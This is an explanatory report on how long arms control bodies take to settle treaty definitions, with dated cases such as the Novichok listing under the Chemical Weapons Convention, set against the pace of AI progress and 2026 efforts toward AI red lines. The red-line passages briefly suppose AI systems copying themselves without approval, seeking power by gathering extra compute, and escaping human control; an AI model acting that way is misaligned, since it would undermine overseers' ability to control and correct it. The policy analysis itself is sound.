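# How Fast Arms Control Bodies Change Definitions, Compared with the Pace of AI Progress

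## Treaty definitions and the bodies that change them

Arms control treaties, in which states agree to limit or give up certain weapons, rely on defined terms. When a new substance or machine appears that those terms do not clearly cover, the member states have to agree on what the terms mean, which has taken anywhere from months to decades. Scientists, campaigners and some governments now want similar prohibitions for artificial intelligence, which they usually call red lines. These red lines could lose their meaning if their terms take longer to clarify than the technology takes to change. In The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, says the ability to govern AI must evolve "just as quickly as the technology itself".

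For treaties, settlement time measures how long a definitional change takes, from when the problem surfaces to the decision that resolves it. A definitional change is any act that alters or clarifies what a treaty term covers, from a formal amendment to an agreed interpretation.

### What a definition does

A treaty's definitions determine what counts as a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. According to a summary by NTI, a US organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, the convention's definition of a chemical weapon includes any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. For example, a waterworks may keep tanks of chlorine, but an army that fills shells with it breaches the treaty.

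The convention also sorts toxic chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with high value as weapons and little or no industrial use, and it has the strictest rules on declaration and inspection. A chemical on none of the lists can still be a chemical weapon; listing changes how closely inspectors watch it. A dispute about definitions may therefore concern the ban itself or only its policing, and states use different procedures to settle each.

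Drafters leave gaps in treaty definitions, often on purpose. They cannot list what nobody has invented yet, and a very exact definition makes it easier for a cheat to stay just outside it. Sometimes negotiators also disagree, and they settle on a vague phrase that everyone will sign. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids the use of riot control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare" but does not define that phrase.

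An AI treaty would have similar gaps. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, proposes a way to close them. Policymakers, regulators and experts first set one boundary where a behaviour is plainly acceptable and another where it is plainly unacceptable. They then work through cases to narrow the grey area between them until what remains hardly matters. The article gives "power-seeking" as a hard case. A system that gathers extra computing power to finish a harmless task has increased its power in some sense, but it is not obvious that anyone should forbid that. The procedure seems sensible, but it is slow and needs a body whose decisions bind the states that signed.

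### Five ways to change a definition

States can change what a treaty term covers in five ways. The table runs from the heaviest procedure to the lightest.

| Way | What happens | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment with ratification | The parties adopt new treaty text, and governments then ratify it at home | As many parties as the treaty requires, first by vote and then by ratification |
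| Simplified technical change | The parties alter an annex or a list by a shorter procedure that the treaty provides | Often every party, with silence counting as a yes; some treaties fall back on a vote if a party objects |
| Binding decision of the parties | The full membership adopts a decision under a power that the treaty gives it | The majority that the treaty sets, or everyone where decisions need consensus |
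| Agreed interpretation | The parties record what an existing term means and leave the text alone | All parties, normally without ratification |
| Practice of the parties | The parties act consistently on one reading of the term | All parties, though a state can consent by staying silent when it should have objected |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon is much harder to change than its schedules of chemicals. The definition is in the body of the treaty. To amend it, a majority of all member states must vote in favour with none voting against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment. With 193 members, that means at least 97 yes votes and 97 ratifications. The schedules are in an annex, and changes to them don't need ratification. If the convention's executive council recommends a change, it is approved unless a member objects within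 90 days, in which case the full conference decides. Members used this procedure to add Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1.

Outside arms control, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer lets its parties use a two-thirds vote, if consensus fails, to tighten the limits on chemicals already on its lists. The result binds even those who voted against it.

Agreed interpretation and practice get their legal force from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is roughly the rulebook for all other treaties. Anyone who interprets a treaty must take into account any subsequent agreement between the parties on how to interpret or apply it, and any later practice that shows the parties agree. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have relied on subsequent agreements for decades, using review conferences roughly every five years to record common understandings of what their ban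 covers.

A procedure with few formal steps can still be slow. An agreed interpretation requires no new text and no ratification, so diplomats could in principle finish one in an afternoon. But it falls under the consensus rule, which means it passes only if no participating state objects. One unwilling state can therefore delay it indefinitely, whereas that state would lose a vote. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have used both methods. In April 2021 they voted to suspend Syria's right to vote in their conference, over the objections of several states. In May 2023 they wanted a consensus document from their five-yearly review but failed to agree on one. Neither dispute was about a definition, and the political stakes differed, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself. Still, anyone estimating how long a definition will take to settle should probably ask about the voting rule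 before asking how hard the science is.

### The organs

Large treaties usually have a standing organisation, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. All its members normally meet once a year in the Conference of the States Parties, which makes the decisions that bind them. The conference seeks consensus on matters of substance and, if that fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting. It also elects a smaller Executive Council of 41 states, which meets several times a year, prepares decisions and makes the recommendations that start a simplified change.

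The Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff under a Director-General, runs the inspections and assesses proposals. Its daily work shapes much of what a term means in practice, but it cannot impose an interpretation of the treaty on a member state. The Director-General appoints the 25 experts on the Scientific Advisory Board, who advise on developments in chemistry but have no vote.

Scientists and inspectors are therefore best placed to notice that a definition is out of date, but diplomats have the power to change it. A problem has to go from the board to the Director-General, then to the council and perhaps to the annual conference, and it can wait for a meeting at each stage.

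Two-party treaties need far less procedure to change. New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission whose delegations met in private, usually twice a year. They could agree to change the treaty's detailed protocol without a formal amendment if the changes did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. Because both governments had to agree, the process was about as fast as treaty law gets when relations were good, but it stopped when they were bad.

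### AI red lines in December 2026

An AI red line is an internationally agreed ban on a specified AI use, behaviour or capability. A ban on a use restricts what people may do with an AI system. For example, it could forbid police to use one for mass surveillance of a public square, even if the system is capable of it. If the ban is on a behaviour, developers must design the system so that it does not, for instance, copy itself without human approval, whoever asks it to.

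The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is the best-known demand for such prohibitions. Three non-profits (The Future Society, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre) launched it on 22 September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and more than 50 organisations signed it, among them former heads of state, Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure they are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but it does not name any specific red lines.

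The Call asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, but even if the campaigners' plan had fully succeeded, states would only have been about to start negotiating a treaty's wording by then. According to CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, states might endorse first proposals at the 2026 AI summit in India and consult more widely at a new UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They could then adopt a UN resolution or a ministerial statement by the end of the year to launch treaty negotiations. The Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, and according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI* it next meets in May 2027. In December 2026, the last month before the deadline, the agreement does not exist.

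Supporters of the idea had run into trouble with definitions early on. In December 2025, The Future Society gathered 76 experts from 16 countries in London to work out which AI risks nobody should permit. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists seven areas that came out of the discussion, from chemical and biological threats to loss of control, and records a dispute over what should count as "material" manipulation. Participants also observed that AI systems had already begun to improve other AI systems and that the process was continuous, so any limit would look arbitrary. Nine months later, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build more capable successors. That may well be the right priority, but the experts The Future Society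 gathered in London had found it very hard to decide where such a limit should go.

Governments have issued many texts, but none creates a binding red line. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September 2026. They want the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. This proposal comes closer than any of the other texts to the bodies an arms control treaty creates, and such a body would need an agreed definition of "capability threshold" from the start. On 9 November, French President Macron announced the Paris Call, in which governments and AI companies back independent evaluations and mechanisms for shutting models down. Libnanews' *International security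 of the AI* (2026) notes that the official communiqué set out no timetable or sanctions. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports CeSIA's complaint that the text lacks enforcement power.

Two weeks later, at the close of the summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a "principles-based" framework for managing AI risk within a year, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The deadline would fall in late 2027, and a framework of principles need not prohibit anything.

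UN votes and talks suggest that states would find it hard to agree on a common text. In November, a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that Western states objected mainly to its passages on sharing technology, and that the resolution expressly excludes military uses. Such resolutions do not bind states. Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

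Neither the United States nor China signed the leaders' declaration of September, and they opened their own channel instead. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two governments also agreed on a line of communication for AI incidents, but they did not settle on shared terms. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of AI, while the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The word "incident" is a more serious problem. The Tribune's commentary points out that no shared definition exists for an AI incident, whereas the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear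 incident looked like.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, but accounts of the agreement differ in scope. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports two versions from an interview that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the next day. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first statement would cover an AI system that picks one target for one drone, but the second quite possibly would not. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the Chinese state agency's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed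 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

The dialogue could eventually become a body like New START's commission, in which two delegations decide together what their terms cover. The dialogue's announced purpose so far is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The two presidents were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

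Some binding prohibitions exist below the global level. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses, such as social scoring, inside the Union. Under the Council of Europe's convention on AI, each party is to assess for itself whether it needs a ban or a moratorium. But no treaty sets a global red line for AI, so nobody can measure how long states take to clarify one. Any comparison between the speed of treaty bodies and the speed of AI is therefore a forecast based on other treaties, above all those on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This forecast may make an AI treaty look faster than it would be, because the Chemical Weapons Convention had its conference, council, inspectors and scientific board in place well before the Novichok question arose, and states would first have to create such bodies for AI.

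## Timing a definitional change: two cases from the Chemical Weapons Convention

Measuring how long a treaty definition takes to change requires choosing a start and an end point. Five events are worth dating: when the problem becomes known, when a member state formally proposes a change, when the members decide, when the change takes legal effect, and when governments write it into national law. Settlement time runs from when the problem becomes known to when the members decide. Official documents usually give the exact date of the decision, but nobody records when a problem becomes known, so settlement time can be months or decades depending on the starting date chosen.

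Two definitional changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention took very different lengths of time. In November 2019 the members added Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, less than two years after an attack with one of them. In December 2009 they agreed on how much of certain toxic chemicals a mixture may contain before a factory has to declare it, more than twelve years after the treaty took effect.

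### The procedure for changing a schedule

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* has a light procedure for changes to the treaty's annexes. Paragraph 4 limits it to administrative and technical matters, but sends every change to the lists of chemicals through it. Paragraph 5 sets out the steps:

1. A member state sends the text of its proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who passes it to all members and to the Executive Council.
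2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General evaluates what it would do to the treaty and its implementation.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Council recommends that members adopt or reject it.
4. Members then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the Council's recommendation stands, whichever way it went.
5. If any member objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session.
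6. The Director-General notifies all members of the decision, and an approved change binds every one of them 180 days later, unless the Council recommends or the conference decides on another period.

The Director-General's 60-day period falls within the Council's 90 days, so an uncontested change should take about 180 days to approve and about 360 days in total to take effect. An objection delays the decision until the next annual conference but does not end the proposal.

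### From the Salisbury attack to Schedule 1

On 4 March 2018 somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent living in the English city of Salisbury, with a nerve agent that also poisoned his daughter. Britain accused Russia, which denied responsibility. At the end of June, Dawn Sturgess, of nearby Amesbury, sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that held the same chemical, and she died in July. OPCW inspectors had collected samples in Salisbury, and in April their laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, which was not on any of the Convention's three schedules.

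Governments began discussing a change to the lists soon after the attack. Guatemala raised the possibility in the Executive Council on 4 April, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a study by Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer. Two weeks later, Russia itself recommended that the Director-General draft a change. Kelle writes that these governments did not fully appreciate that only a member state, not the Director-General, can start the procedure. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands filed a joint proposal on 16 October, more than seven months after the attack.

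The dates from there on come from the OPCW's *Recommendation for a Change to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), and from Kelle.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in Salisbury | 4 March 2018 | – | – |
| Joint proposal | 16 October 2018 | 226 | No limit |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 59 | 60 days |
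| Council recommends adoption | 14 January 2019 | 31 | 90 days from the proposal |
| Russia objects | 9 April 2019 | 85 | 90 days |
| Conference adopts the change | 27 November 2019 | 232 | Next session |
| Director-General notifies members | 10 December 2019 | 13 | No fixed number of days |
| Legal effect | 7 June 2020 | 180 | 180 days |

The decision came 633 days after the attack, and the change took legal effect 826 days after the attack. Each step with a deadline took nearly all the time allowed. The evaluation took 59 of its 60 days, the Council made its recommendation exactly 90 days after the proposal, and Russia objected in the last week it could. The deadlines seem to have determined how quickly the process moved. The two longest waits were the ones with no fixed number of days, which were the months before anyone filed a proposal and the months between the objection and the annual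 conference.

Without an objection, the change would have passed in mid-April 2019 and taken effect around mid-October. One state's written objection therefore delayed it by about eight months.

### What Russia's counter-proposal did

Russia gave a scientific reason for objecting. Sanders-Zakre reports in *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* that Russia's foreign ministry called the joint proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" and described one of the chemicals in it as "theoretical". The Canadian foreign ministry called the objection obstruction.

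Russia had also filed its own proposal at the end of November 2018. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes its five parts. Two covered a small portion of the Novichok families in the joint proposal. The others would have added one more Novichok agent, two families of carbamates, and a group of chemicals that some publications had described as alternative structures for Novichoks. Carbamates are nerve agents of a different chemical type, which the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons.

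In February 2019 the Council rejected all five parts of the package together because of the group of alternative structures. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat had found that these chemicals did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Under paragraph 5, a rejection also becomes final if nobody objects within 90 days. Burundi objected to the rejection on the same day that Russia objected to the joint proposal, so both texts went to the conference in November.

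This put Russia in a better bargaining position. In February it had a rejected text, while its opponents had a recommendation from the Council. By April the conference had to decide on both proposals. Russia suggested merging them into a compromise document, but the three sponsors of the joint proposal insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the part that the Secretariat had faulted, which removed the main technical reason for rejecting the rest.

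Russia probably could not have blocked the joint proposal for good, since the conference could have outvoted it, but a vote would have split the members. The revised package let Russia support a list that it had helped write and that included chemicals from American as well as Soviet research. Kimball also reports in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia shifted its position once other states accepted its additions. At the conference, no delegation asked to speak. According to the daily report by CBW Events, the chair adopted both proposals with one fall of the gavel, the formal proceedings took a few seconds, and the delegates applauded.

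The Russian counter-proposal seems to have added little delay beyond that caused by the objection, because the conference was not going to meet before November anyway. It also added a single Novichok agent and two carbamate families to Schedule 1, alongside the two large Novichok families from the joint proposal.

### National law

The change bound every member on 7 June 2020, but governments had to adjust their own rules to make sure companies and laboratories followed it. Singapore published its order a month earlier and brought it into force on 7 June, according to Enviliance's *Singapore adds new substances covered by Chemical Weapons Prohibition Act*. The United States scheduled its final rule for publication on 7 January 2021, according to a notice reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations*. The change came into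 force for Canada on 5 February 2021, according to Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023).

So two of the three governments that had proposed the change were seven and eight months late in completing it at home. The American rule came 1,040 days after the attack. None of these governments was resisting the change, which suggests that ordinary rule-making takes months even with political will.

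### Where the clock starts

All these figures start with the attack in Salisbury, but Novichoks were not new in 2018. Former Soviet weapons scientists say they developed them at a research centre in Shikhany, Russia, from the 1970s on. Western governments knew about the programme by the 1990s, while the convention was taking shape. Costanzi and Koblentz explain that these governments left the agents out of the negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and to avoid advertising a new class of nerve agent to anyone who might copy it.

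Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who worked in the Soviet programme, later published the agents' chemical structures in a memoir, which Costanzi and Koblentz date to 2009. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011. Kelle reports that the board could not confirm the published claims because the structures differed between publications and many came with no experimental data.

| Start of the clock | Date | Time to the decision in November 2019 |
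|---|---|---|
| The treaty takes effect without Novichoks on its lists | April 1997 | 22 years and 7 months |
| Mirzayanov publishes the structures | 2009 | More than 10 years |
| The Scientific Advisory Board considers them | April 2011 | More than 8 years |
| Attack in Salisbury | March 2018 | 21 months |
| Joint proposal | October 2018 | 13 months |

Each of these dates is defensible for some purpose. The proposal is the right start for judging the Article XV procedure, because earlier delays were not part of it. The year 1997 is better for measuring how long inspectors worked from an incomplete list. The attack is probably the fairest start for settlement time, because within weeks of it every member had laboratory evidence of a nerve agent outside the schedules. Before that, the governments that knew were keeping quiet, and the members' scientific advisers could not check what they read.

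The same difficulty would arise with an AI red line. A developer can measure a new capability internally long before any government hears of it, and may have commercial or security reasons not to disclose it. A settlement time counted from public disclosure would leave out the period between measurement and disclosure.

### What listing changed

Using a Novichok as a weapon was illegal before its listing took effect in 2020, because the convention's general purpose criterion bans toxic chemicals based on their intended use, whether or not they are listed. The listing brought the agents under the Schedule 1 rules on declaration and inspection.

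Those rules are fairly demanding. A state that runs or plans a small facility for making the newly listed agents must give the OPCW its location and a detailed description. The state must also report other sites that handle the agents for protective, medical or research purposes, let inspectors in, and declare in advance each year what it intends to do there. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt. The OPCW's staff published guidance for members on these duties five months before they took effect (OPCW, 2020).

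States did not have to declare sites they had dismantled before the change took effect. In April 2018, a month after the attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the Shikhany centre. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if Russia finished by June 2020, it would never have to declare the site under the new rules. Any delay between a problem becoming known and a rule taking effect is therefore useful to a state with something to hide.

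Listing also helped with detection. The Executive Council later approved reference data on the newly listed chemicals for the OPCW's analytical database, which laboratories use to identify samples. But the list left out another Novichok family that Costanzi and Koblentz had already named. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Laboratories analysing samples from him found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on any of the schedules.

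### A percentage that took twelve years

The mixtures case is duller and probably more typical of most treaty work. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that can serve as weapons or as ingredients for them but also have some peaceful uses. Part A lists the toxic chemicals, and part B lists the ingredients. An asterisk marks a part A chemical with special thresholds, which is why OPCW documents use the phrase "Schedule 2A and 2A*".

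Factories often handle such chemicals as a small fraction of a mixture. The convention requires a declaration if the chemical is easy enough to recover, and its total weight large enough, to pose a risk to the treaty's aims. It leaves the percentage threshold to guidelines that the conference must adopt. The diplomats who prepared the OPCW's work failed to agree on a threshold and handed the question over unresolved, so in this case the problem was already known when the treaty took effect on 29 April 1997.

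The members disagreed mostly over money and risk. A low limit requires more factories to file declarations and receive inspectors, while a high limit could let someone keep a large quantity of a toxic chemical in diluted form and extract it later. While no common limit existed, each government applied its own, and firms in countries with low limits had costs that their competitors elsewhere did not.

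Trade made the question harder because the convention bans sales of Schedule 2 chemicals to states outside the treaty, starting three years after it took effect. The treatment of mixtures could therefore also determine what companies could export. In the OPCW's *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations* (1999), an interim decision of July 1999, the conference held that members should resolve the export and declaration questions together. It also recognised "important economic and administrative dimensions" for industry.

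Under that interim decision, a factory would have to declare a mixture if both the amount of the chemical and its concentration exceeded certain limits. The concentration limit was "yet to be determined", and the conference asked the Council to recommend one.

Members then dealt with the easier chemicals. In May 2000 they agreed on limits for Schedule 2B and for Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that industry uses on a large scale, but not for Schedule 2A. The Scientific Advisory Board advised on 2A in February 2001, and in 2004 the conference clarified the related question of how factories count chemicals they make and use up themselves. At the review conference of April 2008, members noted "with concern" that there was still no limit for 2A.

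They finally set it on 2 December 2009. Under OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits* (2009), a factory need not declare a mixture that contains 1% or less of a Schedule 2A or 2A* chemical. If the mixture contains between 1% and 10%, the factory is exempt only if the amount of the chemical it produces, processes or consumes in a year stays below the threshold for inspection. Neither exemption applies above 10%.

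The settlement time was 12 years and 7 months. Almost nine of those years came after the scientists had given their advice, so a lack of scientific input can hardly explain most of the delay.

The decision set no deadline for implementing the limits. Members were to do so "as soon as practicable", each under its own constitutional process. In 2013 a review conference called on the states that had not yet implemented them to hurry. OPCW's *Third Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2013) shows that the secretariat was by then on its third questionnaire on implementation. It sent out a fifteenth in July 2025.

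In its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025), the OPCW secretariat asked states that had "yet to inform or update" it whether they expected to implement the limits in 2026. The survey does not include a count of these states, and some may have changed their rules without reporting it, so it does not show how many are failing to comply. But more than fifteen years after the decision, the OPCW still lacked a complete record of which states apply it.

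### Why the Novichok change moved faster

The members listed Novichoks 21 months after the attack, compared with more than 12 years for the mixtures. The most obvious difference is that in the Novichok case a woman had died and two permanent members of the UN Security Council were accusing each other in public. Governments called extra meetings of the Executive Council within weeks. No comparable event made the mixtures a priority.

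The two changes also affected industry very differently. The Scientific Advisory Board reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks, so hardly any company stood to lose from the listing. A limit on mixtures affected ordinary chemical plants in many countries, and governments had reason to protect those plants.

Procedure probably mattered too. Once the three governments had filed their proposal, Article XV set a deadline for each participant to act and specified what would happen if nobody objected. The treaty also required the conference to adopt guidelines on mixtures, but it set no deadline, and each state could keep its own rule until the conference adopted them. The voting rule doesn't explain the difference, since the conference could have decided either question by a two-thirds vote.

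Two cases are too few to separate these causes, and the comparison also depends on when we start counting. For the limit on mixtures, the natural starting point is April 1997, because the treaty required guidelines from then on. Counted from the same date, the Novichok listing took ten years longer, and it moved quickly only after someone had used the weapon.

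## From months to decades: the wider record and what explains it

Other disputes extend the range of timescales set by the Novichok listing and the limit on mixtures. The table lists those two cases and five more from fastest to slowest, with autonomous weapons last because states have not settled that dispute.

| Case | Problem surfaces | Decision | Legal effect | Decision rule | Settlement time |
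|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tanks in naval units (CFE Treaty) | November 1990 | 14 June 1991 | 9 November 1992, with the treaty itself | Consensus of 22 states | 7 months |
| Novichok listing (Chemical Weapons Convention) | March 2018 | November 2019 | June 2020 | Two-thirds vote available, not used | 21 months |
| "Intrusion software" (Wassenaar Arrangement) | May 2015 | December 2017 | Through national law; March 2022 in the United States | Consensus of 41 states | 31 months |
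| Theatre missile defence (ABM Treaty) | November 1993 | 26 September 1997 | Never | Agreement of both sides, later of five states | 46 months |
| Low-concentration limit (Chemical Weapons Convention) | April 1997 | December 2009 | No common date | Two-thirds vote available, not used | 12 years 7 months |
| Aerosolised chemicals that act on the central nervous system (Chemical Weapons Convention) | October 2002 | 1 December 2021 | On adoption | Two-thirds vote, used | 19 years 1 month |
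| Autonomous weapons (Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons) | May 2014 | None yet | None | Consensus of 128 states | 12 years 7 months so far |

As with the Novichoks, each delay is counted from when all the parties could see that a term was causing trouble. The starting point matters most for the aerosolised chemicals. Counting from 2014, when Australia first raised the question with the OPCW's members, would cut the delay from 19 years to seven.

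### Disputes over an existing text

In November 1990, 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped the tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment each side could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Soviet Union had moved several army divisions to its navy and argued that tanks in coastal defence and naval infantry units did not count. The other signatories read the caps as covering all such equipment on land, regardless of who commanded it, and held back ratification. Diplomats debated the issue in the treaty's Joint Consultative Group, which had begun meeting before the treaty entered into force, while generals and foreign ministers negotiated at a higher level. On 14 June 1991, without any change to the treaty's text, the Soviet Union pledged to offset the 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery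 pieces in the disputed units.

The dispute over missile defence lasted much longer. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to forgo almost all defences against strategic missiles, the long-range missiles they aimed at each other. Article VI also barred them from giving other defences, such as anti-aircraft systems, the ability to counter strategic missiles. But the treaty did not state the speed or range at which a missile became strategic. That year a Pentagon official gave the Senate the US interpretation, which counted targets faster than two kilometres a second as strategic.

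The gap began to matter after the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States planned new defences against shorter-range missiles like the Scuds that Iraq had fired. THAAD, the most ambitious land-based system, would have to hit missiles with ranges of up to about 3,000 kilometres, and an interceptor that could do that might also hit some strategic warheads. In November 1993 the American delegation to the treaty's standing commission proposed that a defence should fall outside the treaty as long as nobody had tested it against a target faster than five kilometres a second. A missile with a range of about 3,500 kilometres reaches that speed, while intercontinental warheads arrive at roughly seven kilometres a second. Russia also wanted to cap the speed of the interceptors.

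By June 1996 the delegations had agreed on interceptors of up to three kilometres a second, but that autumn Russia refused to sign without a deal on faster ones. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin broke the deadlock at a summit in Helsinki in March 1997, and ministers signed the texts in New York in September. The texts limited the targets used to test faster interceptors and ruled out basing them in space, but they left each government to judge for itself whether a given system complied, so the hardest part of the definition was still partly open after 46 months.

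The texts then needed ratification. Agreed interpretations normally don't, but Congress had insisted on a say in this one. Russia ratified the texts in 2000. Clinton never sent them to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to abandon the treaty, and the United States withdrew from it in June 2002.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and some governments took this to include anaesthetics that police could spray to make people unconscious. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs, which killed more than 120 hostages. On 1 December 2021 the OPCW's conference decided by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, that using such aerosols does not count as law enforcement. Russia and China voted against the decision. It needed no ratification, but lawyers could dispute whether it counts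 as an agreement among the parties on the treaty's meaning, because ten states opposed it.

The fourth dispute, over software, shows how a definition can be wrong from the day states adopt it. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a non-treaty agreement whose members, 41 states at the time, decide by consensus which weapons and sensitive technology to list. Each member then controls exports under its own law. In December 2013 they added tools connected with "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a device's protections to take data or run outside commands. They were targeting companies that sold spying tools to repressive governments.

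Security researchers use much the same methods to find flaws that need repair. The new control covered the systems for making and delivering intrusion software and the "technology" for developing it, but not the software itself. An explanation of how to exploit a flaw could count as technology, so a researcher in Texas who wanted to warn a software firm in Germany might have needed an export licence. The US government published a draft rule in May 2015 and received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. It withdrew the draft and went back to the other members. The members made small changes in December 2016, and a year later they exempted disclosing flaws and responding to cyber incidents.

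The members largely agreed on the aim, so they spent most of those 31 months working out what the wording covered and waiting for the annual meeting that could change it. Meanwhile, the European Union applied the original wording from the end of 2014, but the American rule did not take effect until March 2022, more than eight years after the members first adopted the control.

### Autonomous weapons: a definition before a treaty

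States are trying to define autonomous weapons before they have a treaty on them. The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it.

Defining a weapon first can be difficult even when nobody has obligations yet, because the definition will decide whose weapons a later protocol could restrict. A government that builds such weapons therefore has strong reason to fight over the wording early, before it knows whether the rules will be strict or mild.

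Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and in 2016 the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). Two years later they gave it the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", again by consensus and without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

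This was the group's first three-year mandate. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the parties asked it to finish as soon as possible, "preferably before the end of 2025", but it finished on the last night of its last session, in September 2026. Governments in the Novichok case also took all the time their deadlines allowed.

The group spent very little of that time in formal meetings. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, telling delegates that it had met formally for ten days a year, or 30 days in all. That is less than 3% of the three years, although he also held many informal consultations. The full membership spent even less time on the issue. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* reports that the yearly meeting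 of the parties in November 2025 shrank from three days to one and lasted 31 minutes.

The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft the chair revised after each round. It included what delegations preferred to call a "characterization", rather than a "definition", of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* gives the wording the group debated in September 2025, and GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) gives the version that followed. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the lawyer Aurel Sari, gives the wording the group adopted.

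| Version | What makes up the system | What it does | Which human stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | An "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | Selects and engages a target | A "human user" |
| December 2025 | A "functionally integrated combination" | Identifies, selects and engages a target | A "human operator" |
| September 2026 | A combination of parts "operating together" | Is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life | A human being operating the system |

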